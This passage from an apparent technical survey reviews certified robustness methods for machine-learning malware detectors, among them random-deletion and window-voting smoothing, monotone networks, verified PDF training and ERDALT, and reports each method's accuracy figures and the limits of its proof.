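so no file can have a certified radius above 138 bytes, however good the network is. The radius also shrinks quickly as the vote gets closer. With 90% of the votes for "malicious" it is 101 bytes, and with 75% it is 57.

Nobody can calculate μ exactly, because a file of n bytes has 2ⁿ possible patterns of deletion. Huang and colleagues draw 1,000 copies to choose the label and another 4,000 to find a lower bound on μ with 95% confidence. If all 4,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound is 0.05^(1/4000), or about 0.99925, and the certified radius is 137 bytes. The certificate is statistical because, for any one file, there is up to a 5% chance that the true μ is below the bound. With the same result, the certified radius would still be 137 bytes at 99.9%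 confidence.

### Results for RS-Del

Huang and colleagues trained MalConv on Sleipnir2, a collection of malware from a public repository and harmless files from a Windows 7 machine with over 300 software packages. They adjusted each detector to a false positive rate of 0.5%. The table shows how the deletion probability affected results on 13,904 test files.

| Deletion probability | Bytes left of one million | Accuracy | Median radius, bytes | Highest possible radius, bytes |
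|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 1,000,000 | 98.9% | – | – |
| 90% | 100,000 | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 50,000 | 97.8% | 13 | 13 |
| 97% | 30,000 | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 5,000 | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

The median radius is at or near its maximum possible value in every row, so at least half the files had almost unanimous votes. A better network could raise these medians by at most a few bytes. Raising them further would require a higher deletion probability, and at 99.9% accuracy fell by 15 percentage points.

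Surprisingly, a detector can work with 0.5% of a file. Huang and colleagues suggest that some signals survive deletion, such as the file's size and the frequency of each byte value, and that others occur in several places. Together, the 1,000 copies also cover nearly the whole file, since the chance that a given byte is missing from all of them is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

At 99.5% deletion, the certified accuracy was 91% for edits of up to 128 bytes. This figure includes both harmless and malicious files. The share of malicious files with a certificate must be between 82% and 93%. The lower bound assumes that every harmless file the detector classified correctly had a certificate, and the upper bound reflects the 6.8% of malware that the detector missed before any edit.

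Smoothing reduced accuracy more on VTFeed, a collection of files submitted to VirusTotal over two weeks in 2020. Accuracy fell from 98.9% without smoothing to 92.1% at 97% deletion, with a median radius of 22 bytes, and to 86.9% at 99% deletion, with a median radius of 68 bytes. The results at 99.5% deletion come only from Sleipnir2, which appears to be the easier collection.

This perturbation set matches real attacks much better than a box around a feature vector does. It contains every working file within 128 single-byte edits of the original, however those edits change the file's entropy, imports or layout. It also contains broken files, but they do not weaken the guarantee, just as impossible vectors in a box do not. Renaming a section, which the guarantee over 39 features did not cover, takes at most eight byte edits, so this set includes it.

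The certificates cover only small edits. At 99.5% deletion, the median radius was 0.06% of the file's length. Huang and colleagues found that two published attacks that alter only header fields changed medians of 17 and 58 bytes, within the typical radius. The median was 17,200 bytes for an attack that moves pieces of code, 34,700 for one that fills unused gaps, and 2.1 million for one that appends sections from harmless programs. Huang and colleagues call certified protection against such large edits an open challenge. They also point out that small edits can evade other tools. In a sample of VTFeed files, 83% of the matches for a set of hand-written detection rules depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so an attacker could avoid most of the matches by changing fewer than 128 bytes.

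### Requiring fewer votes for malware

The ceiling of 138 bytes assumes that both labels need half of the votes. But evasion concerns only malware, so a developer can give malware more protection and harmless files less. If "malicious" needs only a share ν of the votes, the radius for malware becomes

r ≤ ln(1 + ν − μ) / ln p

With ν = 0.05, the smoothed detector flags a file if 5% of its copies look malicious, and the ceiling for malware rises to 597 bytes. A harmless file then needs 95% of its copies to look harmless, and its ceiling falls to 10 bytes. Huang and colleagues measured median radii of 578 bytes for malware and 10 for harmless files with this setting. They kept the false positive rate at 0.5% by making the underlying network less likely to label a copy malicious. The detector missed 6.6% of malware, about the same as before.

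The gain eventually reverses. At ν = 0.01 the median was 582 bytes, against a ceiling of 918, and at ν = 0.005 the median fell to 506. Protection for malware therefore improved about fourfold with no visible loss of accuracy, but the larger attacks still change far more bytes than this protection covers.

Another way to enlarge the radius is to count edits in bigger units. Huang and colleagues used a disassembler, a program that translates machine code back into readable instructions, to group the bytes of each instruction, then deleted whole instructions at random. At 99.5% deletion, the median radius was 137 units and accuracy was 96.8%. One unit can contain several bytes. But the guarantee counts differences between the disassembler's output for the original file and for the altered one. If a small change makes the disassembler divide a stretch of code differently, one edited byte may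 count as many edited units.

### The cost of thousands of copies

With 95% deletion, Huang and colleagues needed 65 hours on a graphics processor to certify the Sleipnir2 test set, or about 17 seconds per file. The ordinary MalConv processed the same files in 5 minutes. On VTFeed, with 97% deletion, certification took 500 hours, compared with 4 minutes for the ordinary network.

Most of this time went into making the copies. In a separate measurement on a one-megabyte file, their program took 10.4 seconds to produce 1,000 copies, and the network took 0.07 seconds to label them. Their code made the copies one after another on an ordinary processor, so better software could make this step much faster.

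Speed matters because many antivirus products run on laptops. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) compared 30 malware detectors, including smoothed versions of MalConv and three other raw-byte networks, and timed each one without a graphics processor. Their speed scores imply about 0.02 seconds per file for MalConv and 1.7 seconds for its random-deletion version, which used only 100 copies of a shortened file. They did not calculate certified accuracy because it would have required about 4,000 copies per file, which would take over a minute at the same rate.

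Randomly smoothed detectors ranked lowest in the overall comparison, largely because they are slow. When Ponte and colleagues left speed out of the score, one random-deletion detector rose from 22nd place to 4th. A company that scans files on its own servers might therefore rank these detectors differently from one that scans files on customers' machines.

### Voting by windows

An attacker who adds a block of data changes thousands of neighbouring bytes, which certificates based on random deletion cannot cover. Saha, Wang and colleagues (2023) designed a certificate for this case in *DRSM*. Their method, called de-randomized smoothing, cuts the input into windows of equal length, has MalConv label each window separately, and takes the majority label. Because MalConv labels every window instead of a random sample, the certificate holds with certainty rather than 95% confidence.

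The certificate is a matter of counting. A contiguous edit no longer than one window can overlap at most two windows. In general, an edit of b bytes can touch at most

Δ = ⌈b / w⌉ + 1

windows of length w, where the brackets mean rounding up. In the worst case, all Δ windows change from "malicious" to "harmless". Each change takes one vote from one side and gives it to the other, so it reduces the lead by two. Ties count as malicious, so a malicious file is safe if "malicious" leads by at least 2Δ votes.

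Suppose there are 24 windows and the edit is no longer than one of them, so it can change at most two votes. A 15 to 9 vote for "malicious" can become 13 to 11, and a 14 to 10 vote can become a tie, which still counts as malicious, so both verdicts are safe. But a 13 to 11 vote can become 11 to 13, and the file may pass as harmless.

Saha and colleagues tested six different window counts on files they had collected in 2022, using an input length of two megabytes. On the same test, ordinary MalConv was 98.61% accurate, and a version limited to non-negative weights in its last layer was 88.36% accurate. The last column of the table gives the certified accuracy for a contiguous edit of 250 kilobytes, so that the rows are comparable.

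| Windows | Window length, KB | Accuracy | Certified accuracy, edit of one window | Certified accuracy, edit of 250 KB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 512 | 98.18% | 12.20% | 12.20% |
| 8 | 256 | 97.79% | 40.85% | 40.85% |
| 12 | 171 | 95.88% | 46.21% | 32.90% |
| 16 | 128 | 93.30% | 49.17% | 31.79% |
| 20 | 102 | 91.15% | 52.68% | 38.82% |
| 24 | 85 | 90.24% | 53.97% | 45.10% |

More windows generally give more certificates but lower accuracy. Saha and colleagues explain that accuracy falls because each window is smaller and so less likely to contain enough evidence of malice. With 24 windows, the detector labeled about 90% of the files correctly but could certify only 54%. For over a third of the files, the label was right but its lead in the vote was too small to certify. With 4 windows, the detector can certify a file only if the vote is unanimous.

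These edits can be hundreds of times larger than those the deletion certificate covers, but they must be contiguous. If the vote is 15 to 9, an attacker who changes one byte in each of four windows might turn it into 11 to 13. The window certificate for one contiguous edit does not cover this attack, although the deletion certificate easily does. Huang and colleagues criticise the assumption of a single contiguous edit because many published attacks change several parts of a file. Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, consider random deletion's radius of 128 too small to be useful because attacks usually change thousands of bytes. Both criticisms are correct, and neither certificate covers a large attack spread over the whole file.

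### When inserted bytes move the rest of the file

The window count assumes that all other bytes stay in place, but a single byte inserted at the front changes every window. Saha and colleagues say that their attacker can modify or add bytes in one contiguous part of the file. The certificate holds for overwritten bytes, but it holds for added bytes only if they are appended in the empty space after the end of a short file.

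To address this problem, Gibert and colleagues pad the headers and each section with zeros before the vote, until the length of each is a multiple of the window length. Every section then starts at the beginning of a window. If an attacker adds a new section, it occupies its own windows, and the contents of the other sections' windows don't change. Inserting bytes in the middle of a section still shifts the rest of that section.

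A new window can add a vote for "harmless", but unlike a changed window, it can't remove one for "malicious". Gibert and colleagues therefore require a lead of only Δ votes for insertions, half as much as for overwriting. This lead appears to be one vote too small when the new bytes begin in a window that is already partly full. Suppose that the vote across eight windows is 5 to 3 for "malicious", and that the last window, labeled malicious, has room for one more byte. The attacker appends exactly one window's length of data. The first new byte fills the last window and may change its label, which would make the vote 4 to 4. The remaining bytes form a ninth window, which could make the vote 4 to 5. Δ is 2 in this example, so the original lead of 2 would have been enough to certify the file. Requiring a lead of Δ + 1 would fix this.

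Gibert and colleagues tested their method on BODMAS files of up to one megabyte, with the newest files in the test set. With 512-byte windows, MalConv was 96.06% accurate, compared with 96.96% without smoothing. The table gives this detector's certified accuracy, with edit size expressed as a share of the original file.

| Size of edit | Overwritten bytes | Inserted bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.36% | 95.83% |
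| 10% | 93.49% | 94.94% |
| 20% | 88.21% | 93.68% |
| 30% | 80.46% | 91.57% |
| 40% | 62.49% | 88.49% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.57% |
| 100% | – | 0% |

The figures reach zero, as they must, when half of a file is overwritten or when as many bytes are inserted as the file already has. Overwriting half of a file can change at least half of the votes, and inserting that many bytes can add as many new votes as there were old ones. If the condition for insertions requires one more vote, the figures in the right-hand column should be slightly lower, mainly because of small files.

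These percentages are much higher than those for DRSM, which certified at most 50% of the files against an edit of 200 kilobytes, a tenth of the input. The data and training differ, but padding may also contribute to the gap. Saha and colleagues fill short files with zeros up to two megabytes, so the 65,536-byte example program would occupy less than one of 24 windows. The other 23 would contain only zeros for any program of that size. Gibert and colleagues divide only the file itself and its small amounts of alignment padding.

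Small files remain a problem with longer windows. In an example from Gibert and colleagues, a 10,000-byte file has three windows of 4,096 bytes. One contiguous edit can overlap two of them, so even a unanimous vote for "malicious" is not safe.

Window voting is fast, because each window is short and the detector reads each byte only once. In the comparison by Ponte and colleagues, it was about as fast as ordinary MalConv or slightly faster. But it did not make MalConv more robust in their attack tests, which included insertions of several megabytes. They suggest that pieces of harmless programs filled many of the windows and outvoted the malicious ones. This is consistent with the certificates, because no majority vote over windows can guarantee the result when an attacker inserts more bytes than the file already contains. Ponte and colleagues tested the smoothed detectors only with files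 optimised against other detectors, because direct attacks would have taken too much computing time, so attacks aimed at the smoothed detectors themselves could be more effective.

### Gaussian noise on feature vectors

The certificates for raw bytes rely on deleting or isolating the attacker's changes. Image researchers usually add noise to every pixel instead. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) applies a formula from the image research to detectors that use the 2,381 EMBER features. The formula comes from a 2019 theorem by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter.

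The theorem concerns Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve. A program adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input, and the network labels the noisy copies. If a share q of the copies gets the winning label, and q is more than ½, then the label stays the same for every change with an L2 distance below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(q)

Here Φ⁻¹(q) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction q of the area under the curve to its left. It is 0 for q = 0.5 and about 1.28 for q = 0.9.

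A detector with a single input shows where the formula comes from. Suppose it labels a file malicious when the noisy value is below a threshold t. For a file with true value x, the share of malicious votes is q = Φ((t − x)/σ), where Φ gives the share of the standard normal curve to the left of a point. To bring this share down to one half, the attacker must raise x to t, a distance of t − x = σΦ⁻¹(q). By the theorem, no network with the same share of votes can lose its majority after a smaller change, whatever its design and number of inputs.

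Giri and colleagues illustrate their certificate with 90 malicious votes out of 100 and σ = 0.3. The Wilson score formula gives a cautious estimate of 0.78 for the true share of malicious votes, so the certified radius is 0.3 × Φ⁻¹(0.78), or about 0.23.

But their copies do not meet the theorem's condition. The researchers divide the features into groups of about 50. For each copy, their program sets a random 20% of the groups to zero, then adds noise to 10% of the features in the remaining groups. Each feature is therefore set to zero in 20% of the copies, receives noise in 8%, and reaches the model unaltered in the other 72% (0.8 × 0.9).

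A simple model shows that the formula can then fail. Suppose that a decision tree labels a file malicious if one feature is below 5, and that a malicious file has the value 4.999. The tree labels 96% of the copies malicious: the 72% with the unaltered value, the 20% with a zero, and about half of the 8% with noise. With 48 malicious votes out of 50, the number of copies that Giri and colleagues use, the formula gives a supposedly safe radius of more than 0.2. If the attacker raises the value to 5.001, a change about a hundred times smaller than that radius, the tree labels the 72% of copies with the unaltered value benign. Only 24% of the votes are still malicious, and the verdict flips.

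Giri and colleagues used a model with 100 decision trees, in which a single feature usually has less influence. The example therefore does not show that their detector fails in this way, only that their formula does not rule it out. In describing one experiment, they mention milder settings, with only 10% of the groups set to zero, which would leave even more features unaltered.

The argument behind random deletion does not justify the certificate either. Setting a group to zero removes any change the attacker made in it, just as deletion removes an edited byte. But this happens to each group in only 20% of the copies, so a change within one group could affect up to 80% of the votes. A certificate would require a design that sets each group to zero in at least half of the copies.

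Even with noise on every feature, two further problems would remain. Giri and colleagues search for the largest σ at which a file keeps its majority, and use it to calculate that file's maximum radius. The theorem assumes the same σ for the original and edited files, so it does not cover a detector that chooses a new σ for each file. They also do not describe scaling the features. Without scaling, a radius of 0.23 is too small to cover a change of one in any count, and noise of 0.3 has practically no effect on a file size in the millions.

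Giri and colleagues also trained a version of MalConv with noise on the 8 learned numbers for each byte. If all of these numbers received noise, the theorem would apply to them. But replacing one byte moves its 8 numbers all the way to those of another byte value, and an insertion shifts the numbers for all later bytes. They report this version's accuracy but no certified radii.

The tests against altered malware provide little evidence of robustness to real edits. They used PyMetaEngine, a tool that changes a program's code while preserving what it does, to rewrite malicious programs. The tool hardly changed the features, so the ordinary detector still caught 99.80% of the rewritten files. The smoothed detector caught 99.86%, but there was little room for it to do better.

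The ordinary and smoothed detectors differed clearly only after Giri and colleagues added artificial noise to the feature vectors of the rewritten files. With noise in 10% of the feature groups, the ordinary detector's recall fell to 94.77%, and with noise in 40%, it fell to 84.14%. The smoothed detector's recall stayed above 99.5%, but it had trained on vectors with the same kind of noise, and the noisy vectors may not correspond to any working files.

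## Guarantees built into the detector

The certificates from random deletion and window voting cover only edits up to a limited size, but an attacker can append megabytes to a file. Some researchers therefore choose one kind of edit and restrict the model so that no edit of that kind, however large, can change a verdict of malicious.

### Monotone detectors

A monotone detector takes advantage of the fact that adding content to a program is easier than removing it. Write x ≤ x′ if no feature has a smaller value in x′ than in x. A detector with score f is monotone if x ≤ x′ always implies f(x) ≤ f(x′). Now suppose that an edit T may raise the features of a file z but never lowers any. Then

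φ(z) ≤ φ(T(z))

f(φ(z)) ≤ f(φ(T(z)))

The first line restates the assumption about the edit, and the second follows because the detector is monotone. If the original file scores above the threshold, the edited file does too. This holds for any number of such edits, of any size, and for every file, including files outside the test set.

The usual way to make a network monotone is to allow no negative weights. Neither a weighted sum with nonnegative weights nor a ReLU can decrease when its inputs increase, so a network built from these layers cannot either. During training, the software resets negative weights to zero after each step. Anyone can confirm that the finished network is monotone by checking its weights for negative values, without a verifier.

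The drawback is that a monotone detector cannot use evidence that a program is harmless. Suppose a detector that is not monotone adds 3 points if a program imports a function that reads keystrokes, subtracts 2 if it imports one that prints documents, and flags any score of 2 or more. A password stealer that imports only the first function scores 3 and is flagged. A word processor that imports both functions scores 1 and passes, but the password stealer also passes once its author adds an unused printing import. A monotone detector cannot subtract points for printing, so if it flags the original password stealer, it must also flag the word processor. In general, a monotone detector raises a false alarm on any harmless file that has all the features of a malicious file it detects, whatever else the harmless file contains.

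In *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, Kouzemtchenko (2018) tried to regain some of the lost accuracy with softer limits on the weights. But if a network's score can still fall when a feature increases, the two-line proof no longer applies.

### Non-negative MalConv

In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) measured how much worse non-negative versions of MalConv and a simpler linear model performed than the ordinary versions. The linear model checks whether a file contains particular six-byte sequences. The researchers trained the models on two million files and tested them on 80,000.

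| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 94.1% | 91.3% | 97.2% | 0.981 |
| Non-negative MalConv | 89.4% | 90.8% | 88.8% | 0.953 |
| Six-byte sequences | 95.5% | 92.6% | 98.7% | 0.996 |
| Non-negative six-byte sequences | 91.1% | 91.5% | 88.5% | 0.955 |

The loss is mostly in recall. Non-negative MalConv missed 11.2% of the malware, four times as much as the ordinary version. Judging by the figures, both versions raised false alarms on roughly a tenth of the harmless files, which is far too many for practical use. The ROC AUC also fell, so the threshold Fleshman and colleagues set doesn't fully explain the loss.

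They then attacked the detectors by appending an unused section to malicious files. For MalConv, they calculated the contents of the section from the network's weights, and 95.4% of 1,000 files evaded detection. For the linear model, adding the 41 sequences with the most negative weights was enough for every file to evade detection. The non-negative linear model has no negative weights, so the attack could not work on it.

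The attack still succeeded against non-negative MalConv for 0.6% of the files, although in theory it should never have succeeded. MalConv pads each file to a fixed length of 2.1 million values with a special end-of-file value. Malicious files in the training set were shorter on average than harmless ones, so the network learned to raise the score slightly for padding. The appended section replaced some of the padding, which lowered the score. Random bytes worked just as well. Because adding content to the file removed padding from the network's input, the first line of the proof was false. Fleshman and colleagues suggest fixing this by setting the learned numbers for the padding value to zero.

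*Mal2GCN* (Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili, 2021) identifies a more general problem. MalConv represents each byte value with learned numbers. Even if none are negative, the numbers for one value can be smaller than those for another, so overwriting a byte can lower the score. Inserting a byte can also lower it, because later bytes move into different windows.

To test this, Kargarnovin and colleagues added harmless-looking code to the source of Lime Crypter, a tool for hiding malware from antivirus products, and compiled 2,000 variants. Ordinary MalConv detected 7.15% of them and the non-negative version 0.08%. They suspect recompiling the program removed many of the byte sequences the network associated with malware. All the variants came from one program, so these rates may not apply to other malware.

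Kargarnovin and colleagues' own detector, Mal2GCN, works on a graph of which functions in a program call which others. For each function, it counts the uses of 500 system functions and 500 text strings. Restricting the network's weights to non-negative values lowered accuracy from 97.44% to 96.41% but raised detection of the 2,000 variants from 40.05% to 100%. Kargarnovin and colleagues guarantee only that the detector withstands code added inside functions that the malware already has. The guarantee doesn't cover new functions, because the network averages over all functions. If two functions have the values 4 and 2, their average is 3, and adding a function with the value 0 lowers it to 2.

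### Features that an attacker can only raise

The first step of the proof depends on which features the detector uses. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) considered which of about 200,000 yes-or-no features an attacker could easily change, and in which direction. They dropped features that were easy to change both ways and redefined others, which left about 100,000.

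| Information | Cheap edit | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Imported libraries | Add an unused library, or load one at run time instead of listing it | One feature per library, whichever way the program loads it |
| Packing tool | Switch to another tool | One feature for all packing tools |
| Digital signature | Remove it | Feature is 1 if a given trusted company has *not* signed the file |
| Number of file operations | Add pointless operations | Features for "at least 1", "at least 2", "at least 4" and so on |
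| Network addresses contacted | Use another server | Dropped |

A monotone detector can use some evidence that a program is harmless, as long as an attacker can't fake it. For example, Incer and colleagues accepted signatures only from well-known companies that had signed at least 100 harmless programs in the training data and no malicious ones.

Incer and colleagues tested the approach on 1.1 million programs that VirusTotal had scanned between 2011 and 2014. Both detectors were collections of decision trees, and many of the features came from running the programs in a sandbox, so neither was purely static. At each of five dates, they trained the detectors on earlier scans and tested them on the next 40,000. On average, the monotone detector caught 61.9% of the malware with a false positive rate of 1.0%. An ordinary detector with all the features caught 74.6% at 0.9%. The difference of about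 13 percentage points includes the effects of both dropping features and the monotone restriction, which they did not measure separately.

Flagging a file when either detector flags it recovers most of the loss. In one test, this combination caught 73% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1.1%. The monotone detector caught 56% of the malware, and the listed edits cannot hide those files. An attacker might still be able to disguise the other 17%, which only the ordinary detector caught.

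This guarantee depends on Incer and colleagues' judgement of which edits are easy to make. They did not check this judgement by trying to remove features from working malware. Packing is the most important edit for a static detector because it can lower many features at once. Fleshman and colleagues explicitly leave it out of their threat model. Kargarnovin and colleagues add that malware can encrypt its strings, or find the system functions it needs while running instead of listing them in the file. Such edits remove evidence from a file without changing what the program does.

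*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the same principle to execution logs. Each new line in the log can only raise the score, so a program cannot lower it by doing something harmless afterwards.

### Verified training on PDF structure

Monotone detectors do not protect against deletions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, trained networks to withstand both insertions and deletions in PDF documents, which can carry code that exploits flaws in PDF readers.

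A PDF file is a tree of objects, with branches below the root for things such as pages, descriptive data and automatic actions. Each of the detector's 3,514 yes-or-no features records whether the file contains a particular path in the tree, such as the path from the root to a script that runs when the file opens. The paths belong to 42 subtrees directly below the root. Chen and colleagues measure an edit by the number of these subtrees it changes. Inserting a thousand pages changes only one subtree, though it can switch up to 1,195 features from no to yes.

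The perturbation set for an insertion in one subtree is therefore a box in which the absent paths of that subtree can vary between 0 and 1 while all other features stay fixed. It resembles the set for byte pairs in Argelich's benchmark, but every absent feature in the subtree can vary instead of a random selection.

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. Verified training adds a second term:

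total loss = loss on the file + upper bound on the loss anywhere in its perturbation set

The upper bound comes from an over-approximation like those that verifiers use. Training lowers the bound, so the network becomes easier to verify as well as more robust. Chen and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 200 ReLUs and calculated CRA for about 3,400 malicious test files. The figures exclude harmless files, so they measure resistance to evasion directly. The table also includes a monotone model of 100 decision trees.

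| Model | Accuracy | False positive rate | CRA, deletions in 1 subtree | CRA, deletions in 2 | CRA, insertions in 1 | CRA, insertions in all 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.95% | 0.07% | 90.25% | 49.82% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained for insertions in 1 | 99.72% | 0.59% | 46.43% | 1.26% | 99.77% | 0% |
| Trained for deletions or insertions in 1 | 99.74% | 0.56% | 99.68% | 85.28% | 91.86% | 0% |
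| Also trained for insertions in all 42 | 99.15% | 1.89% | 99.03% | 58.58% | 99.00% | 88.99% |
| Monotone decision trees | 99.04% | 1.78% | 7.67% | 0% | 99.04% | 99.04% |

The ordinary network was almost perfectly accurate, but none of the malicious files had a certificate against insertions in even one subtree. Training against insertions alone fixed this but made the network weaker against deletions. Training against both made it highly robust to both, but raised the false positive rate from 0.07% to 0.56%, or from 2 to 15 of the 2,698 harmless test files. Protection against unlimited insertions raised the rate to 1.89%, or 51 files.

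The monotone model's result for insertions is probably better than the table shows. Chen and colleagues used its overall accuracy, 99.04%, as its CRA, but most of its errors were false alarms. The figures imply that it missed only about 11 of the 3,448 malicious files, which would make its CRA for insertions about 99.7%.

Any change to the tree consists of insertions and deletions, so the basic edits cover every change to it. Changes that leave the paths intact do not affect the features. However, the guarantees cover only a limited number of combined edits. The third network in the table has one guarantee for insertions and another for deletions, but neither covers a file with both. The guarantees also start from the tree that the detector's own software extracts, and PDF readers differ in how they interpret damaged files.

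Chen and colleagues also tried attacks that the guarantees did not cover. When they moved malicious objects into a harmless PDF, the third network detected none of the 250 resulting files. Verified training did make evasion harder for an automated search that combined edits. The search eventually succeeded for every PDF tested, but it had to change as many as 475 features, compared with 133 for the ordinary network.

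### Properties that hold for every input

A CRA of 99% applies only to the test files, and malware changes over time. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) therefore trained detectors to satisfy global properties, which hold for all possible inputs. They define five such properties, including monotonicity.

| Property | What must hold for every input |
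|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Raising a chosen feature never lowers the score |
| Stability | Changing one chosen feature to any value moves the score by at most a constant c |
| High confidence | If the detector is at least, say, 98% confident that an input is malicious, changing an easily altered feature does not reverse the verdict |
| Redundancy | To reverse such a confident verdict, an attacker must change features in each of several groups |
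| Small neighbourhood | If no feature moves by more than ε standard deviations, the score moves by at most c × ε |

A strict enough stability guarantee also provides the high-confidence guarantee. The detector flags an input if its score is 0 or more, and a confidence of 98% corresponds to a score of ln(0.98/0.02), or about 3.9. If changing a feature can never lower the score by more than this amount, changing that feature alone cannot reverse a malware verdict made with at least 98% confidence.

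To make such proofs feasible, Chen and colleagues used a collection of rules instead of a neural network. Each rule adds a number to the score if conditions such as "fewer than two background threads" hold. The conditions divide all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and the score is constant within each. The verifier can therefore use integer linear programming, which finds whole-number solutions to linear inequalities, to search for two inputs that violate a property. If no solution exists, the property holds for all inputs.

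Training alternates between improving the detector and repairing it:

1. A standard method adds a decision tree, in the form of rules, to improve accuracy.
2. The verifier searches for a pair of inputs that violates one of the required properties.
3. If it finds a pair, the software adds a constraint that rules out this violation, and retrains the rules subject to all constraints so far.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the verifier proves every property. The software then adds another tree.

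One example is a detector for web pages that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. More background threads should make a page more suspicious, but the verifier finds that a page with one thread scores higher than an otherwise identical page with three. The software then adds the constraint R₁ ≤ R₂, where R₁ is the score of the page with one thread and R₂ the score of the page with three, and retrains the detector. The method can fail if the constraints contradict one another, but any detector it produces has the required properties.

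For mining pages, a detector with four of the properties still caught all the malicious pages, but its false positive rate rose from 0.3% to 3.2%. For Twitter spam accounts, enforcing all five properties lowered recall from 87.0% to 81.6% and raised the false positive rate from 2.3% to 2.4%. Training an ordinary model took about a minute. Training a model with global properties took a median of 25 minutes on the mining pages, 29 hours on the spam accounts and three days on a larger collection of spam links.

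Chen and colleagues did not test the method on program files. Their largest dataset had 25 features, about a hundredth as many as an EMBER vector, so it is unclear whether the verifier could handle a detector that uses EMBER vectors. Global properties also do not ensure that a detector catches any malware, and they do not help against new malware that scores low from the start.

As with Incer and colleagues, people chose which features count as easy to alter. For Twitter accounts, Chen and colleagues had some evidence of what changes cost. They examined 6,125 advertisements on an underground forum, where accounts with names of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average and those with longer names $298, so they treated a short name as expensive to obtain. A similar survey of what malware developers charge for particular changes would provide better evidence for the lists of easily altered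 features in program files.

### ERDALT and the structure of robust detectors

Gimenez and colleagues asked whether a robust detector has to be monotone. A detector is robust against a set of edits if an attacker can't use any sequence of them to change its verdict from malicious to harmless. A two-line proof shows that a monotone detector is robust if the edits can only increase its feature values. They also claim the converse, that every robust detector consists of a preprocessing step, which converts the original features into new ones, followed by a monotone detector.

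The proof sorts all feature vectors by the detector's score. The step g replaces each vector with its place in this order, and a second function, h, converts each place back into a vector with the same score. The score rises with the place, so the part after g is monotone.

The proof has a gap because it assumes that edits in M never lower the score, whereas robustness only forbids the score from falling below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, an edit may lower the score from 0.9 to 0.8, which moves the file down in the order. Using verdicts instead of scores fixes this. Let g(x) be 1 if the original detector flags x and 0 if it does not. Because the detector is robust, no edit in M can turn a 1 into a 0, so attackers can only raise this feature. A monotone detector that flags a file when the feature is 1 gives the same verdicts as the original.

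The claim is therefore correct for verdicts, but it does not help in finding a robust detector, because g already contains a complete one. It still shows that the monotone restriction need not reduce accuracy if the preprocessing is good enough. The practical problem is finding suitable features.

Gimenez and colleagues tried two solutions. For the certified version, they trained monotone models on 40 hand-picked features that are hard to lower without the program's source code, such as the numbers of sections and imported functions. They excluded byte shares, which fall when an attacker adds other bytes. The guarantee assumes the attacker does not have the source code, so it does not cover attacks by the malware's own developer.

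The other version, ERDALT (Empirically Robust by Design with Adversarial Linear Transformation), learns the preprocessing from examples of attacks. Its first layer, L, calculates weighted sums of the original features, and the layers above it are monotone. Suppose that an attacker replaces a call to the system function CreateFile with a call to an equivalent, CreateFileEx. The counts of the two functions change by

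δ = (−1, +1)

One feature falls, so a monotone detector that uses the separate counts might be open to evasion. But if L adds the two counts together, the sum does not change. More generally, because L is linear, a sequence of edits with changes δ₁, δ₂ and so on gives

L(x + δ₁ + δ₂ + …) = L(x) + L(δ₁) + L(δ₂) + …

If L(δ) has no negative outputs for any possible edit, no edit can lower an input to the monotone layers, so the score cannot fall.

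This proof requires a complete, finite list of the changes δ that edits can cause. Gimenez and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that an edit changes the features by the same amount in every program. That is reasonable for counts but wrong for byte shares. Adding 16,384 zeros to the 65,536-byte example program raised the share of zeros by 15 percentage points, but the same addition would raise the share by less than 2 points in a program ten times as long with the same initial share. ERDALT also learns from a limited number of examples, and its training penalises negative values of L(δ) but does not rule them out. Gimenez and colleagues therefore call it empirically robust, not certified.

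The training set contained 12,000 malicious and 12,000 harmless Windows programs. The robustness test ran eight automated attacks, each limited to 60 seconds, on 200 malicious programs that the model had detected. The last column shows the share of these programs for which every attack failed.

| Features | Model | ROC AUC | Resisted all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 chosen by hand | Monotone network (certified) | 0.690 | 100% |
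| 40 chosen by hand | Monotone decision trees (certified) | 0.762 | 100% |
| 40 chosen by hand | Ordinary network | 0.899 | 100% |
| 40 chosen by hand | Random forest | 0.946 | 98.5% |
| EMBER | Ordinary network | 0.916 | 82.0% |
| EMBER | Monotone network | 0.874 | 71.5% |
| EMBER | ERDALT | 0.930 | 96.0% |
| EMBER features that no example attack lowered | Random forest | 0.952 | 100% |

The certified models were much less accurate than the others. With the same 40 features, the monotone restriction lowered the network's ROC AUC from 0.899 to 0.690. The ordinary network, which has no guarantee, also resisted every attack, so this test could not show the benefit of certification. Even if no attack succeeds on 200 programs, the evasion rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, and a longer or more specialised attack might succeed more often.

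With EMBER features, the monotone network did worse than the ordinary one on both measures. Many of these features can fall when an attacker adds content, so the monotone restriction reduced accuracy without providing a guarantee. Adding ERDALT's linear layer to the monotone network largely solved this problem, and the combination did better than the ordinary network on both measures. But a random forest, a simpler model in which many decision trees vote, did better still after Gimenez and colleagues removed every feature that an example attack had lowered.

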